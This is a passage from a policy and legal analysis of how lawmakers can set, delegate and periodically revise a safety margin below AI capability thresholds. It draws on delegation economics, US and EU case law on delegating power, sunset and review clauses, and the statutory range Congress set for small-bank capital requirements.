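The floor is never worse than the alternatives, because a rule-maker could always set it low enough to leave the developer complete freedom or high enough to leave none. As the bias grows, the floor rises and the developer's knowledge becomes less useful. At a bias of 5, the developer would always choose the floor, so the rule-maker might as well fix the number.

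An outdated floor also does less harm than an outdated fixed number. Suppose gains grow until the right margin lies between 13 and 23 points, but nobody updates the law. A fixed margin of 10 would have an average loss of 72. With a floor of 9, the developer with a bias of 4 would choose between 9 and 19 points, for a loss of 16. The floor would no longer restrain the developer, who would still widen the margin as the evidence changed. If the right margin instead fell to between 1 and 11 points, the floor would be too strict, but its loss would be 17, compared with 24 for the fixed number.

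The result still holds when some assumptions change. Alonso and Matouschek found that a single permitted range is best when the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's. In *Robust Delegation*, Alonso, Gan and Hu (2026) studied a principal that doesn't know the agent's preferences and wants the best worst-case outcome, and also found that a single range is best if the agent chooses only one number.

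AI developers decide how hard to test their models as well as how large a margin to set. Weak testing can cancel the protection of a strict minimum margin, so a minimum margin also needs a minimum standard of elicitation.

The classic theory also assumes that the agent already knows the facts, but a developer has to pay engineers to find out how much more its model can do. If the law fixes the margin whatever they find, the developer has less reason to pay them. Ball and Gao studied an agent that must spend effort to learn the facts. When its bias is small, the best rule keeps the limit at one end but also forbids decisions close to the one the agent would choose in ignorance. For a developer that would otherwise pick 8 points without investigating, the rule might forbid anything from 7 to 9, so that the developer would do better to investigate than to guess. Ball and Gao also found that,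 under some conditions, the principal does better with a slightly biased agent than with an unbiased one, because this kind of pressure then harms the principal less.

Nobody is likely to pass a law that allows margins of 6 and 10 but not 8. Requiring developers to publish the calculation behind their margin would serve a similar purpose, since a developer that hadn't investigated would have nothing to publish.

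### What legislators tend to delegate

We can't predict from this what legislators will do, because they have their own reasons for keeping or delegating a decision. Epstein and O'Halloran (1999), in *Delegating Powers*, compare Congress to a company that must decide whether to make a part itself or buy it from a supplier. Writing detailed laws takes time and expertise and invites members to trade favours. Delegating avoids those problems, but officials may pursue their own aims. Epstein and O'Halloran argue that legislators, who want above all to be re-elected, choose whichever option does them less political harm.

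Their example of a subject that legislators are happy to delegate is airline safety, which is highly technical and brings politicians little credit when planes don't crash but plenty of blame when they do. Congress keeps control of tax policy, by contrast, because tax breaks for particular industries are politically valuable. Capability margins look much more like airline safety than tax policy, so on this theory Congress would probably delegate them.

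The comparison fails in one important way, because a capability margin could be far too narrow for years without anything going wrong. Epstein and O'Halloran think delegated power over airline safety is fairly easy to monitor because failures are so visible. They also warn that legislators who lack the time or expertise to make a decision will lack it when supervising whoever makes the decision for them. In the model, a regulator's bias could therefore grow without Congress noticing.

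Congress has sometimes used a faster procedure that avoids both a detailed statute and an ordinary agency. For about twelve years it had blocked the closure of military bases, largely because members fought for the ones in their own districts. In 1988 it set up an independent commission to list bases to close or reorganise. Nobody could amend the list. Once the defence secretary had accepted all of it, it would take effect unless Congress rejected it within 45 working days. The commission recommended closing 86 bases and reorganising 54 more, and Congress let the list stand. It used nearly the same procedure three more times by 1995.

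If a similar commission proposed a margin every year and had no bias, its average loss with the invented drift and surprises would be 24.5, the lowest of any arrangement so far. But base closures are a favourable case, because the commission spread the closures across many districts, while a wide AI margin would burden a few companies that could concentrate their lobbying on it.

### When a precise rule repays its cost

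The expense of producing a precise number also matters, along with speed and bias. Ehrlich and Posner (1974), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking*, treated the precision of a law as an economic choice and counted obsolescence among the drawbacks of precision. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, emphasized timing. Lawmakers settle the content of a rule before people act, while a court or an official settles the content of a standard afterwards. In this legal sense, "duties begin at 50 points" is a rule and "keep an adequate margin" is a standard. This meaning of "standard" is unrelated to the technical standards that engineers write.

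Kaplow argues that rules usually cost more to create, while standards cost more to apply, because everyone who uses a standard has to work out what it requires. People are also more likely to follow the law if they can cheaply find out what it requires before they act. He treats the law's complexity as a separate issue. A formula that depends on recent gains and the method of release is more complicated than a flat 10 points, but both are rules because lawmakers settle them in advance.

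Whether a precise rule is worth drafting depends on how often it will apply. Lawmakers draft it once, and it saves work each time somebody uses it. A precise speed limit is worth the effort because millions of people drive. A rule for advanced AI would apply to far fewer cases. In their statement accompanying the European Commission's safety chapter, the chairs said they had drafted it assuming that its duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers.

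Suppose, using invented figures, that it costs €3 million to research and agree on a precise margin, and that each risk assessment costs €100,000 less under that margin than under a vague one. The precise margin pays for itself after 30 assessments. If it goes out of date after two years, whether it pays for itself depends on how many assessments providers carry out in that time.

| Providers | Assessments each per year | Assessments in two years | Savings | Net result |
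| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 1 | 10 | €1 million | Loss of €2 million |
| 10 | 1 | 20 | €2 million | Loss of €1 million |
| 15 | 2 | 60 | €6 million | Gain of €3 million |

The number of cases may grow. The chairs cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the AI Act's compute threshold within a few years. But they wanted the Commission to keep the duties from applying to most of them, for example by raising the threshold. If the Commission follows their advice, a precise margin will still save little.

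Supporters of a precise rule can reply that the number of cases matters less when each one could be a disaster. If a better margin reduced the chance of a €1 billion catastrophe by 0.3 percentage points over its lifetime, it would be worth €3 million even if it saved no work. A standard is also badly suited to such harm, because by the time a court decides that a margin was inadequate, people may have died and the developer may not have enough money to compensate the victims.

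That is a good argument for settling the margin before a model's release, but the margin can differ between models. With only 5 to 15 providers, a regulator could decide on each model separately, as a licensing agency would. Ten decisions at an extra €100,000 each would cost €1 million, a third of the price of the general rule, and each would use the latest evidence. Developers would have less notice, and the regulator would need safeguards against treating them unequally. An outdated number is also more dangerous when the potential harm is severe, so a legislature that pays for a precise rule for that reason should expect to pay for frequent revisions too.

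## How much of the decision a legislature may lawfully hand over

A legislature that wants somebody else to set the margin has to write a law that survives in court. American and European judges both limit how much of a decision lawmakers can give away, and to whom. Three invented clauses, each describing how far below the capability threshold duties begin, help to compare the two systems:

- "a margin of 10 points"
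- "an adequate margin, having regard to measured elicitation gains"
- "the margin in the current edition of standard X"

A clause that sets the margin at 10 points keeps the decision with the legislature. A clause that requires an "adequate margin" leaves the decision to whoever applies the law, and one that adopts the "current edition" of a standard gives it to the private committee that writes the standard.

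### The guidance Congress must give

The US Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress. Since 1928 the Supreme Court has let Congress leave decisions to an agency if the statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. Judges generally ask whether the statute makes clear what policy the agency must pursue and where its power ends.

Almost every statute survives a challenge under the nondelegation doctrine, which limits how much power Congress may hand over. A Harvard Law Review case comment, *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, calls the doctrine "remarkably lax" and notes that the Supreme Court has struck down only two statutes under it, both in 1935. One let the President ban certain oil shipments without any criterion for when to do so, and the other let him approve codes of "fair competition" for the whole economy.

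The closest precedent for a capability margin is *Whitman v. American Trucking Assns., Inc.* (2001), a U.S. Supreme Court case about the Clean Air Act's instruction to EPA to protect public health with "an adequate margin of safety". Trucking companies and several states challenged new limits on ozone and particulates, and an appeals court agreed that EPA had no criterion for deciding "how much is too much". These pollutants do some harm at any concentration above zero, so there was no obvious scientific basis for choosing a particular limit.

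The Supreme Court upheld the delegation anyway. It read the Act as requiring limits that were sufficient but no stricter than necessary, and held that Congress did not have to specify how much harm was too much. Broader powers need more guidance, however. Congress can let EPA define a "country elevator", a type of grain store, without any direction, but it must give substantial guidance on air limits that affect the whole economy. A margin that binds a dozen AI developers probably needs a level of guidance between the two.

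The guidance also has to be in the statute. In *Whitman* the justices said an agency cannot fix an unlawfully vague delegation by choosing to use its power narrowly. If Congress told a regulator only to "set a margin", with no purpose or criteria anywhere in the law, the regulator could not fix the delegation by publishing a sensible formula.

The U.S. Supreme Court confirmed this lenient approach by six votes to three in *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Congress had told the Commission to collect "sufficient" money from telecommunications companies to subsidise service for groups such as rural and poor households. The challengers argued that Congress had to set a rate or a cap. The majority replied that a cap of $5 trillion would meet that demand without restraining anyone, while "sufficient" ruled out collecting too much as well as too little. Similarly,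 if the threshold is 60 points, a law that allowed "any margin up to 60 points" would contain a number but still let the regulator cover every model. A law that required an "adequate" margin for a stated purpose would limit the regulator more.

The majority also accepted that Congress could define the subsidised services as an "evolving level" that the FCC updates as technology changes. If Congress had instead defined them as a landline in every home, the programme would be obsolete. So a regulator can revise a margin without a new act, as long as the criteria for revising it stay in the statute.

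The FCC already updates a figure by formula, as an AI regulator could. Every quarter it divides the programme's projected costs by the companies' projected revenue and publishes the resulting rate, which takes effect unless the FCC changes it within 14 days. The rate was 25.2% for the first quarter of 2022. The case was about delegation and did not settle how much public comment each update needs.

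### What a regulator can read into a statute

The Court kept this lenient test even though several justices had shown interest in a stricter one. An article in the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, *Notice & Comment*, suggests that the Court did so because it had already found other ways to restrain agencies.

For forty years, U.S. judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), they must decide for themselves what the statute means, although they can still learn from the agency's view. But sometimes the best reading is that Congress gave the agency a choice. The Court cited a nuclear safety law under which companies must report defects that could create a "substantial safety hazard, as defined by regulations", and said that words such as "appropriate" and "reasonable" can also leave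 an agency some flexibility. In such cases, judges check that the agency stayed within its limits and explained its decision properly.

Suppose a statute requires "an adequate margin" without naming anyone to set it, and the regulator wants 14 points while a developer wants 5. The developer could argue that the meaning of "adequate" is a legal question for the judge. If the statute instead required "a margin that the regulator shall set by regulation", the judge would ask only whether the regulator had the power to set 14 points and good reasons for doing so. The same applies to the definition of a "new model", which affects what counts as an elicitation gain. Another *Notice & Comment* article examined the authorities that the Court cited on delegation and found less guidance in them than lawyers had hoped, which is a good reason for a legislature to make the grant explicit.

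Under the major questions doctrine, judges presume that an agency lacks power over matters of great economic and political significance unless Congress has clearly granted it. In 2022 the Supreme Court used the doctrine to stop EPA from relying on a vague provision to shift electricity generation away from coal. A margin that delayed the release of a leading AI model might cost its developer billions, so the developer would probably challenge the margin under the doctrine. A regulator that relied on a general power to write "minimum requirements" for safety frameworks would be more vulnerable to that challenge than one that Congress had told to set the size of the margin.

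The justices disagree about how much to rely on the major questions doctrine. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six of them held that a power to "regulate" imports in an emergency did not let the President impose tariffs. According to the law firm Dorsey, only three of the six relied on the doctrine, so that part of the opinion is not a precedent. A clear grant of power in an AI law should satisfy both the justices who relied on the doctrine and those who did not.

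Congress would be unwise to rely on a national security exception to the nondelegation doctrine. The government might argue that the doctrine doesn't apply to AI that could help make weapons, and Justice Kavanaugh noted in a separate opinion in *Consumers' Research* that the Court had not used it in national security cases. But a rule about when American companies may sell a product looks much like ordinary regulation.

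Congress should also specify whether the regulator may consider cost. In *Whitman* the Court held that EPA could not, because the "modest words" of the clause, including "adequate margin", did not give the agency such an important power. But in 2015 the Court held that EPA had to consider cost when deciding whether a different rule was "appropriate and necessary". A regulator told to set an "adequate" AI margin might therefore have to ignore the burden on harmless models, while one told to set an "appropriate" margin might have to weigh it. The Court in *Whitman* also relied on other parts of the Clean Air Act that explicitly mentioned cost, so judges could read the same words differently in an AI law.

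### The President's control over the regulator

Until recently, Congress could try to protect a regulator from political pressure by creating a commission whose members the President could dismiss only for misconduct or neglect. In June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court largely ended that option in *Trump v. Slaughter*. President Trump had fired two members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) because keeping them was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The Court ruled for him six to three and overruled the 1935 case that had allowed such protection. It counted making binding rules as executive power, so the President could almost certainly dismiss at will the members of an AI commission that set margins by rule.

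On the same day, the Court upheld the protection of the Federal Reserve's governors because of the Fed's distinct history. A new AI regulator could hardly claim a similar one. The ruling matters less for the FRONTIER Act, whose Under Secretary would work inside the Commerce Department anyway.

A President who dislikes a margin can therefore replace the people who set it, though the existing rule stays in force until their successors give reasons for changing it. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) describes procedures Congress could still require, including a minimum number of members for any decision and supermajority votes. Suppose an AI commission had five members, no more than three from one party, and needed four votes to narrow the margin but only three to widen it. Narrowing it would then take at least one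 vote from outside the larger party. If the President fired the two members from outside that party, the remaining three could not narrow the margin until replacements arrived.

Such rules make an agency slower, and nobody knows how the courts would treat a rule designed mainly to frustrate the President. *Slaughter* mostly removes one possible objection to delegation by letting the President dismiss members of independent agencies. In 2025 Justice Kavanaugh had suggested a stricter test for delegations to these agencies because no elected official answered for their decisions.

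### When a private body may decide

In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. Four years later it upheld a replacement under which boards of coal companies proposed prices and a government agency approved, rejected or changed them. Private bodies can therefore advise an agency, but the agency has to make the decision.

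The agency's approval can be almost automatic. In *Consumers' Research*, a private company owned by an association of telecommunications carriers produced the quarterly projections, and the FCC rarely changed them. The majority thought this was irrelevant because the figures had no effect until the FCC approved them. A standards committee could therefore calculate a new margin every quarter, provided the regulator had a real opportunity to reject it.

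Private enforcement is more doubtful. In 2020 Congress let a private corporation write and enforce national rules for thoroughbred racing. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck the law down because, as Judge Duncan later recalled, the corporation's rulemaking was not subordinate to the FTC. Congress then gave the FTC authority to reject the corporation's rules (Bloomberg Law). In June 2026 the same court accepted the rulemaking but again rejected the corporation's powers to open investigations, impose fines and sue (Thornton, 2026, *For Second Time in Two Years, Fifth Circuit Rules HISA Enforcement Provisions Are Unconstitutional*). Other appeals courts disagree with the Fifth Circuit (Congressional Research Service, 2026), so the law differs between parts of the country.

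The verifiers in the July FRONTIER Act would be fairly safe from legal challenge under either view, because they would report and advise, and the Under Secretary would specify when developers had to act. A verifier that could fine a developer or block a release by itself would be much easier to challenge.

### Fixed editions and future ones

Lawmakers who cite the 2027 edition of a standard can read its margin before they vote, but if they cite "the current edition", they also adopt whatever the committee writes in 2030. Agencies may incorporate only a specific edition by reference. That limit doesn't bind Congress, but a statute that adopted future editions without any agency approval would resemble the coal law that the Supreme Court struck down in 1936.

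State courts apply their own constitutions and disagree about whether a law may adopt the latest edition of a private guide. Pennsylvania used to assess injured workers under the "most recent edition" of a guide by the American Medical Association. A rating below 50% could limit a worker's benefits to 500 weeks. In 2017 the state's supreme court struck this down because the association could change the formula however it liked. Legislators responded in 2018 by naming the sixth edition. In 1996, New Mexico's supreme court had upheld a reference to the latest edition of the same guide.

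California's courts have been relatively permissive about delegation. In 1968 the state's supreme court approved a proposal to tie firefighters' pay in the city of Alhambra to average pay in Los Angeles. Alhambra would not control the Los Angeles figure, but Los Angeles had its own reasons not to overpay firefighters, and the court treated that as a safeguard. A standards committee full of AI developers would provide a weaker safeguard, because its members would benefit from a narrow margin.

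New York's courts look closely at whether an agency has made a policy choice that belongs to legislators. In 2014 the state's highest court struck down New York City's 16-ounce limit on sugary drinks because a city agency had made such a choice. The new AI office in the Department of Financial Services could face the same objection if it used a general rulemaking power to set a margin.

### What EU lawmakers must keep

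In the EU, Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets a law give the Commission power to supplement or amend that law's "non-essential elements". Essential elements must stay in the law. The law must also define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the power, a stricter requirement than an intelligible principle.

In 2012 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, annulled sea-border rules that the Council had adopted under a delegated power. The rules covered stopping ships and where to take the people aboard. Because they involved political choices between competing interests and affected fundamental rights, the Court held that the EU's legislators had to make them.

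A dispute over car exhausts shows how a margin can raise this problem. EU law limited nitrogen oxides from new diesel cars to 80 milligrams per kilometre. When the Commission introduced road tests, it let cars emit 2.1 times the limit (168 milligrams) at first and 1.5 times (120 milligrams) later, to allow for measurement error and give manufacturers time to adapt. Paris, Brussels and Madrid sued, and in 2018 the EU's General Court held that the Commission had unlawfully changed an essential element of the law. The Court of Justice set that judgment aside in 2022, but only because the cities had no right to sue.

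The Commission's existing power to update the AI Act's thresholds and indicators would probably cover a margin that helped to identify models with systemic risk. The Commission would need a clearer basis in the Act to set a margin that determined whether a company could release a model, because that would involve a larger political choice.

The limits on delegating to other bodies come from a 1958 case brought by Meroni, an Italian steelmaker. The Commission's predecessor had let two private bodies run a scheme that charged steelmakers levies to even out the price of scrap. The Court annulled the decision against Meroni. Under the Meroni doctrine, an EU institution can give another body only clearly defined executive powers whose use it can check against objective criteria, not discretion that amounts to making policy.

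The Court relaxed the doctrine in 2014. Britain had challenged the power of the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), an EU agency, to ban short selling (betting that a share's price will fall) in an emergency. The Court upheld the power because the law specified when ESMA could act, whom it had to consult and how long a ban could last. An EU agency could probably set a capability margin under similarly precise conditions. The case for letting a private committee set one would be weaker, because ESMA is a public body. The AI Office doesn't have this problem, because it is part of the Commission.

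Private bodies write harmonised standards, but in a 2016 case about defective building stone in Ireland, the Court held that such standards are part of EU law because the Commission requests, checks and cites them. The Court can therefore interpret them, and changes to them are also a public matter.

A 2022 ruling concerned an EU law that required cigarette manufacturers to measure tar and nicotine by methods set out in international standards, which the public had to buy. A Dutch anti-smoking group objected that the testing machines left open tiny holes in the filter that smokers cover with their fingers and lips, so the tests understated what people inhaled. The Court allowed the law to refer to the standards, but held that they could bind the public at large only if the EU published them in the Official Journal. The unpublished standards still bound companies that had access to them.

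### The three clauses compared

These predictions assume that each clause imposes binding duties on developers.

| Clause | United States | European Union |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "a margin of 10 points" | Valid, but only Congress can change it | Valid, and the Commission can change it only if the law allows this |
| "an adequate margin, having regard to measured elicitation gains" | Probably valid, but judges may decide what "adequate" means | Probably valid as a duty on developers, but too vague as a power for the Commission |
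| "the margin in the current edition of standard X" | Doubtful in federal law, and depends on the state elsewhere | Doubtful unless the Commission approves each edition |

The 10-point clause needs to name a test and include a way to change the number. EU lawmakers can let the Commission amend the number in the law by delegated act. In the US, only a new act can amend a statute, as the Supreme Court held in 1998 when it struck down the President's power to cancel individual items of spending. Congress can get much the same result with a default like the pesticide margin for children. The clause could read "10 points, unless the regulator sets a different margin by regulation", followed by the criteria for doing so.

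The "adequate margin" clause would be stronger if it named the decision-maker and stated how cautious to be. It could say, "The regulator shall by regulation set a margin sufficient, but no wider than necessary, to cover four in five of the elicitation gains recorded on comparable models in the past year." If the recorded gains were 4, 6, 9, 12 and 14 points, the margin would be 12 points. The legislature would have decided how much risk to accept, leaving the regulator to decide which models were comparable and whose tests counted. An EU version should also limit the Commission's power to a fixed period, such as five years.

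In the US, safer wording for the "current edition" clause would be "the margin in the 2027 edition of standard X, or in any later edition that the regulator approves". The law should also give the regulator criteria for approval and the power to reject or change the committee's number. In the EU, the usual approach would be to keep the standard voluntary, state in the law how much protection the margin must provide, and have the Commission cite each new edition in the Official Journal. Under either approach, new editions would no longer take effect automatically, so lawmakers who want fast updates should set a deadline for the official decision on each edition.

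## Sunset clauses, review clauses and statutory ranges

A deadline for revising a capability margin matters only if there are consequences when officials miss it. Legislatures can force a revision or share the decision in several ways, and these methods differ most in what applies if nobody acts.

| Device | What triggers a change | Who acts | If nobody acts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sunset clause | A date in the law | The legislature | The margin ends, or a default replaces it |
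| Review clause | A date or new evidence | A regulator or expert panel | The old number stays |
| Statutory range | The regulator's own decision | The regulator, within limits | The old number stays |
| Indexed formula | New data | Whoever does the arithmetic | The last figure stays, unless the law names another |
| Emergency power | A sudden danger | The regulator | The old number stays |

### The theory of expiry dates

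Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, argues that temporary and permanent laws differ only in what happens if the legislature does nothing. Passing any law takes a lot of work, so whoever has to assemble a majority is at a disadvantage. Opponents of a permanent margin need a majority to repeal it, while supporters of a temporary one need a majority to keep it.

Gersen thinks temporary laws suit newly recognised risks, because lawmakers know little when they first act and can use what they have learned when the law comes up for renewal. He finds the same idea in Alexander Hamilton's defence of the US Constitution's two-year limit on army funding. Hamilton expected the limit to make Congress debate the army regularly, in view of the voters. But Gersen has doubts about Hamilton's argument, because legislators may pass a temporary law more readily and examine it less closely at each renewal.

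An expiry date also changes who can block a decision. In the First Congress, Elbridge Gerry argued that a tax law without an expiry date would let the President or a single house prevent its repeal. If the law has one, a single house can end it by not voting to renew it.

Ranchordas (2015), in *Sunset clauses and experimental regulations*, accepts that expiry dates make the law less certain for a while, but argues that laws may need temporary uncertainty to keep up with society. The length of the period matters. In another article, Ranchordas describes a US tax credit for renewable energy that came up for renewal every three years, although a wind farm takes three to seven years to develop. Investors couldn't count on the credit, and long-term investment slowed.

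No single expiry period suits a capability margin, because the evidence changes quickly and developers plan security more slowly. A legislature could set an early expiry date for the size of the margin but no expiry date for the duty to maintain one. Developers would then know that they needed safeguards in place at some point below the dangerous level of capability, even if the required distance below it changed.

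### What happens at renewal

Colorado passed one of the first general sunset laws in 1976, and many other US states followed, mostly putting end dates on agencies rather than on rules. The period is typically four to twelve years, according to the Mercatus Center (2015), and legislative staff or state auditors usually carry out a review before it ends. Ranchordas concludes that legislators renewed most of these clauses "ad nauseam", so supposedly temporary arrangements became permanent.

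The Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, which summarises a 2025 study by one of its authors, is more favourable to sunset laws but describes a similar pattern. Early reviews eliminated agencies of little value. The surviving agencies then learned how to pass reviews, and the process became routine. The study also links sunset laws to a 27% rise in a state's output per person within ten years. That estimate is too large to take at face value, and it shrinks when the researchers exclude poorly matched states.

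*New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation* (Bar-Siman-Tov, 2017) reports that in Israel, by contrast, most of the temporary laws in one study did expire, but it still found reason to doubt that they led to better regulation. One explanation, from *The Legisprudential and Political Functions of Temporary Legislation* (Bar-Siman-Tov and Harari-Heit, 2019), is that Israeli governments sometimes added an expiry date to win over opponents or avoid scrutiny. The same paper found that government bills with expiry dates passed significantly more often than government bills in general. Kysar (2011) also rejects the claim that expiry dates tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility.

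An expiry date is supposed to make a rule's supporters prove that it is worth keeping. *Effectiveness of sunset legislation and review clauses* (Wegrich, Shergold et al., 2005), a survey of nine countries and the EU, concluded that expiry dates mainly mobilize a rule's defenders. These are often specialist agencies, ministries and interest groups that know the subject well and have reasons to work together. People who want the rule gone rarely have such strong allies.

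A new AI margin might lack such strong defenders, because its regulator would have had little time to gather allies against a few rich companies.

### Lapses that few people wanted

A rule can end even when almost every legislator supports it. In 2006 Congress gave the Department of Homeland Security the power to regulate security at chemical plants that terrorists might target, but only for three years. Congress kept renewing the power until July 2023, when the House voted 409 to 1 for another extension. One senator objected to passing the extension without a full vote, the Senate left for the summer, and the power ended. The department could no longer enforce its rules at the roughly 3,200 sites they had covered or check workers against a terrorist watch list. Two years later, Congress still hadn't restored the power.

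Something similar happened to a 2015 law that protects companies from legal claims when they share information about cyberattacks. It lapsed on 30 September 2025, the day before a government shutdown began, and Congress revived it in November for only eleven weeks. The AI bill that Obernolte and Trahan drafted in June 2026 would have extended it to 2035, according to a summary from Trahan's office.

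Agencies can also lose their own rules by accident. In Australia, many agency rules end automatically after ten years. The Attorney-General must give Parliament a list of the rules due to end on each date, and can do so up to 18 months ahead (Federal Register of Legislation, *Lists of Sunsetting Legislative Instruments*). The responsible agency then reviews each rule and decides whether to repeal it, remake it or seek a postponement (Australian Attorney-General's Department guidance). The law firm Maddocks cautions in *Don’t let the sunset on your legislative instruments* (2017) that agencies can easily run out of time even with that warning.

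A margin might keep some of its influence after it lapses. *After the sunset* shows that temporary laws can still affect behavior after they expire. A developer that had already built strong security would probably keep it, but would have no duty to protect its next model in the same way.

### Three defaults

The law can specify what replaces a margin if legislators don't act before it expires. In the table, the capability threshold is 60 points and the expiring margin is 10 points.

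| Default | Duties start at | Who can afford to wait | Who needs a decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No margin | 60 | Developers | Anyone who wants a margin |
| The old margin of 10 | 50 | Whoever prefers 10 to the likely new number | Whoever wants a change |
| A wider margin of 15 | 45 | Anyone who wants more caution | Developers |

Kouroutakis (2020), in *The Virtues of Sunset Clauses in Relation to Constitutional Authority*, compares a sunset clause to an alarm clock that gives an inactive authority a reason to act. The default margin after expiry determines who will press the authority to act. Developers only have to stall if the margin falls to zero, but if it widens to 15, they have a reason to ask for a review and hand over evidence for a narrower margin.

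US law on hazardous waste shows that a strict default can help get a regulator to finish on time. In 1984 Congress set dates after which companies could no longer bury certain wastes unless EPA had issued treatment standards for them. For the earlier groups of wastes, companies only had to meet some extra conditions if a standard was late, and EPA put off many of those standards. For the last group, the default was a complete ban. Companies that might otherwise have welcomed a delay now needed EPA to finish, and EPA met the deadline of 8 May 1990.

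A strict default doesn't guarantee a decision. In 2011 Congress told a committee of its members to find $1.2 trillion in savings, with automatic spending cuts if they failed. Both parties disliked the cuts, but the committee failed anyway and the cuts began in 2013. Legislators may also cancel a default they find too harsh. Between 2003 and 2014 Congress stepped in 17 times to stop a formula from cutting doctors' Medicare fees. A default margin should therefore be wide enough to bother developers but not so wide that legislators will suspend it. A margin of 15 points might work, but a ban on all releases probably wouldn't.

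### The three-year limits in the June 2026 draft

The draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) would have barred states from specifically regulating the development of AI models. The ban would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it. "Development" included deciding before release whether a model met "safety or capability thresholds", so the ban would probably have covered state rules on margins. The draft's requirement for large developers to hire licensed verifiers would also have ended after three years.

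If Congress did nothing, states could regulate development again, and developers would no longer need federal audits. Developers who wanted one national rule would therefore press Congress to renew the ban on state laws, and supporters of outside audits would press it to renew the audit requirement. Because both provisions would expire on the same day, Congress could renew them as a package, but it could also deadlock over the package and let both lapse.

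Three years might be too little time to judge the audits. Ranchordas recommends that an experimental rule last long enough to produce meaningful results. Under the later FRONTIER Act's timetable, very large developers would have had about two years to hire a verifier, so a three-year limit would have left Congress about one year of results.

### Reviews that lead to decisions

A review clause avoids a lapse because the old number stays in force, but officials may never do the review or may ignore its findings. The OECD's *Better Regulation Practices across the European Union* describes the evaluation of existing rules as "relatively undeveloped" in its member countries.

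In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (2010), Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen define planned adaptation as a programme that revises its rules when new knowledge appears and also works to produce that knowledge. They found that such programmes were uncommon in US health, safety and environmental regulation.

One of their cases is EPA's regulation of fine particulates. When EPA tightened the limits in 1997, critics questioned a Harvard study linking the particles to early deaths. Congress paid for a research programme, and an independent institute reanalysed the study's confidential data. The reanalysis, published in 2000, largely confirmed the original results. For capability margins, the equivalent would be to pay for the missing retests of older models and let an outside team see developers' private records.

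Air safety, another of their cases, shows the value of an independent panel. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and recommends changes but can't make rules, so it doesn't have to defend rules it wrote. The Department of Transportation, whose aviation agency makes the rules, must answer each recommendation within 90 days and explain any refusal. A panel on elicitation gains could recommend a new margin every six months, and the regulator would have the same duty to reply.

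If a statute sets a deadline for a review, a court can order the agency to finish it, as happened with EPA's overdue review of its limit on lead in air. A court can do little to enforce an instruction to review a number "periodically". Courts can also check the quality of a review. Ranchordas describes a 1975 case in which a federal appeals court found that the Federal Power Commission had repeatedly extended an experiment with advance payments for natural gas without "a meaningful review, analysis, and evaluation" of the results. The court sent the matter back to the commission. Ranchordas would require regulators to announce their criteria beforehand, publish the evaluation and give fuller reasons if they depart from its findings.

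The choice of criteria can largely decide a review's result. Wegrich and colleagues found that evaluating a rule's benefits strengthens its defenders, while evaluating its costs strengthens people who want to remove it. A review of a capability margin should count both kinds of error. It might report that two of the past year's 20 models crossed the threshold without safeguards, while seven had duties but never came close to the threshold.

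### The range Congress set for small banks

In 2018 Congress told three bank regulators, the OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC, to create a simple capital requirement for banks with less than $10 billion in assets and to set it between 8% and 10%. The percentage is a bank's core capital, mostly shareholders' money, divided by its total assets. At 9%, a bank with $1 billion in assets needs more than $90 million of capital. Banks can choose this requirement over a more complicated one that weighs the risk of each asset. The regulators' *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2026) gives the history and their reasons.

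| In force from | Requirement | Who decided | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 2020 | 9% | Regulators | To keep capital at about its existing level while reducing paperwork |
| April 2020 | 8% | Congress | Temporary relief during the pandemic |
| January 2021 | 8.5% | Regulators | A gradual return to 9% |
| January 2022 | 9% | Regulators | The end of the temporary relief |
| July 2026 | 8% | Regulators | Too few banks had chosen the simple requirement |

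In mid-2025, 84% of small banks qualified for the simple requirement, but only 48% of those had adopted it. Lowering the requirement to 8% raised the share that qualified to an estimated 95%. In *Statement on Community Bank Leverage Ratio Proposal by Governor Michael S. Barr*, Barr (2025) supported seeking public comment on the change and noted that many eligible banks had not opted in. The regulators published the proposal in December 2025, and the rule took effect seven months later.

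The range let regulators revise the number without a new act, while Congress kept control of the limits. But the pressure on regulators was one-sided. They received about 30 comments, many from banks and trade associations, and nobody opposed the cut. Banks had also asked for 8% during a separate review, required by law, to find "outdated or otherwise unnecessary" bank regulations. Such a review is much more likely to lower a number than to raise it. In six and a half years, the regulators never used the upper half of the range.

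The cut may well be harmless, since the median bank using the simple requirement held 11.9%. But 8% is the lowest number the regulators can set, and the industry is now trying to change the range itself. According to ICBA (2026), a lobby group for small banks, a bill in Congress would change the range to between 6% and 8%. The current 8% would then be the highest number permitted. The House passed the bill in July by 270 votes to 155 (Independent Banker, *House passes ICBA-supported reg relief bill*, 2026), but it still needed the Senate's approval.

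A range of 8 to 16 points for a capability margin would let a regulator start duties anywhere from 44 to 52. Like the Basel output floor, the 8-point minimum would limit how far anyone could reduce protection. The law should also specify a starting number, because bank regulators took 19 months to bring in their first number and a similar delay would leave developers with no margin.

### A formula with a floor and a cap

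A legislature could keep the same range but use a formula to set the margin within it. For example, the margin could equal the 90th percentile of the elicitation gains that testers measured on released models over the past 12 months, with a floor of 8 points and a cap of 16. Unlike a margin with a built-in yearly increase, this margin could rise or fall with the measured gains.

Here are ten invented gains, in order: 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 9, 10, 12 and 14 points. The simplest definition of the 90th percentile is the smallest gain that is at least as large as nine in ten of them. That is the ninth gain, 12 points, so the margin is 12 and duties begin at 48. The law has to specify the definition because two other methods in common spreadsheet programs give 12.2 and 13.8.

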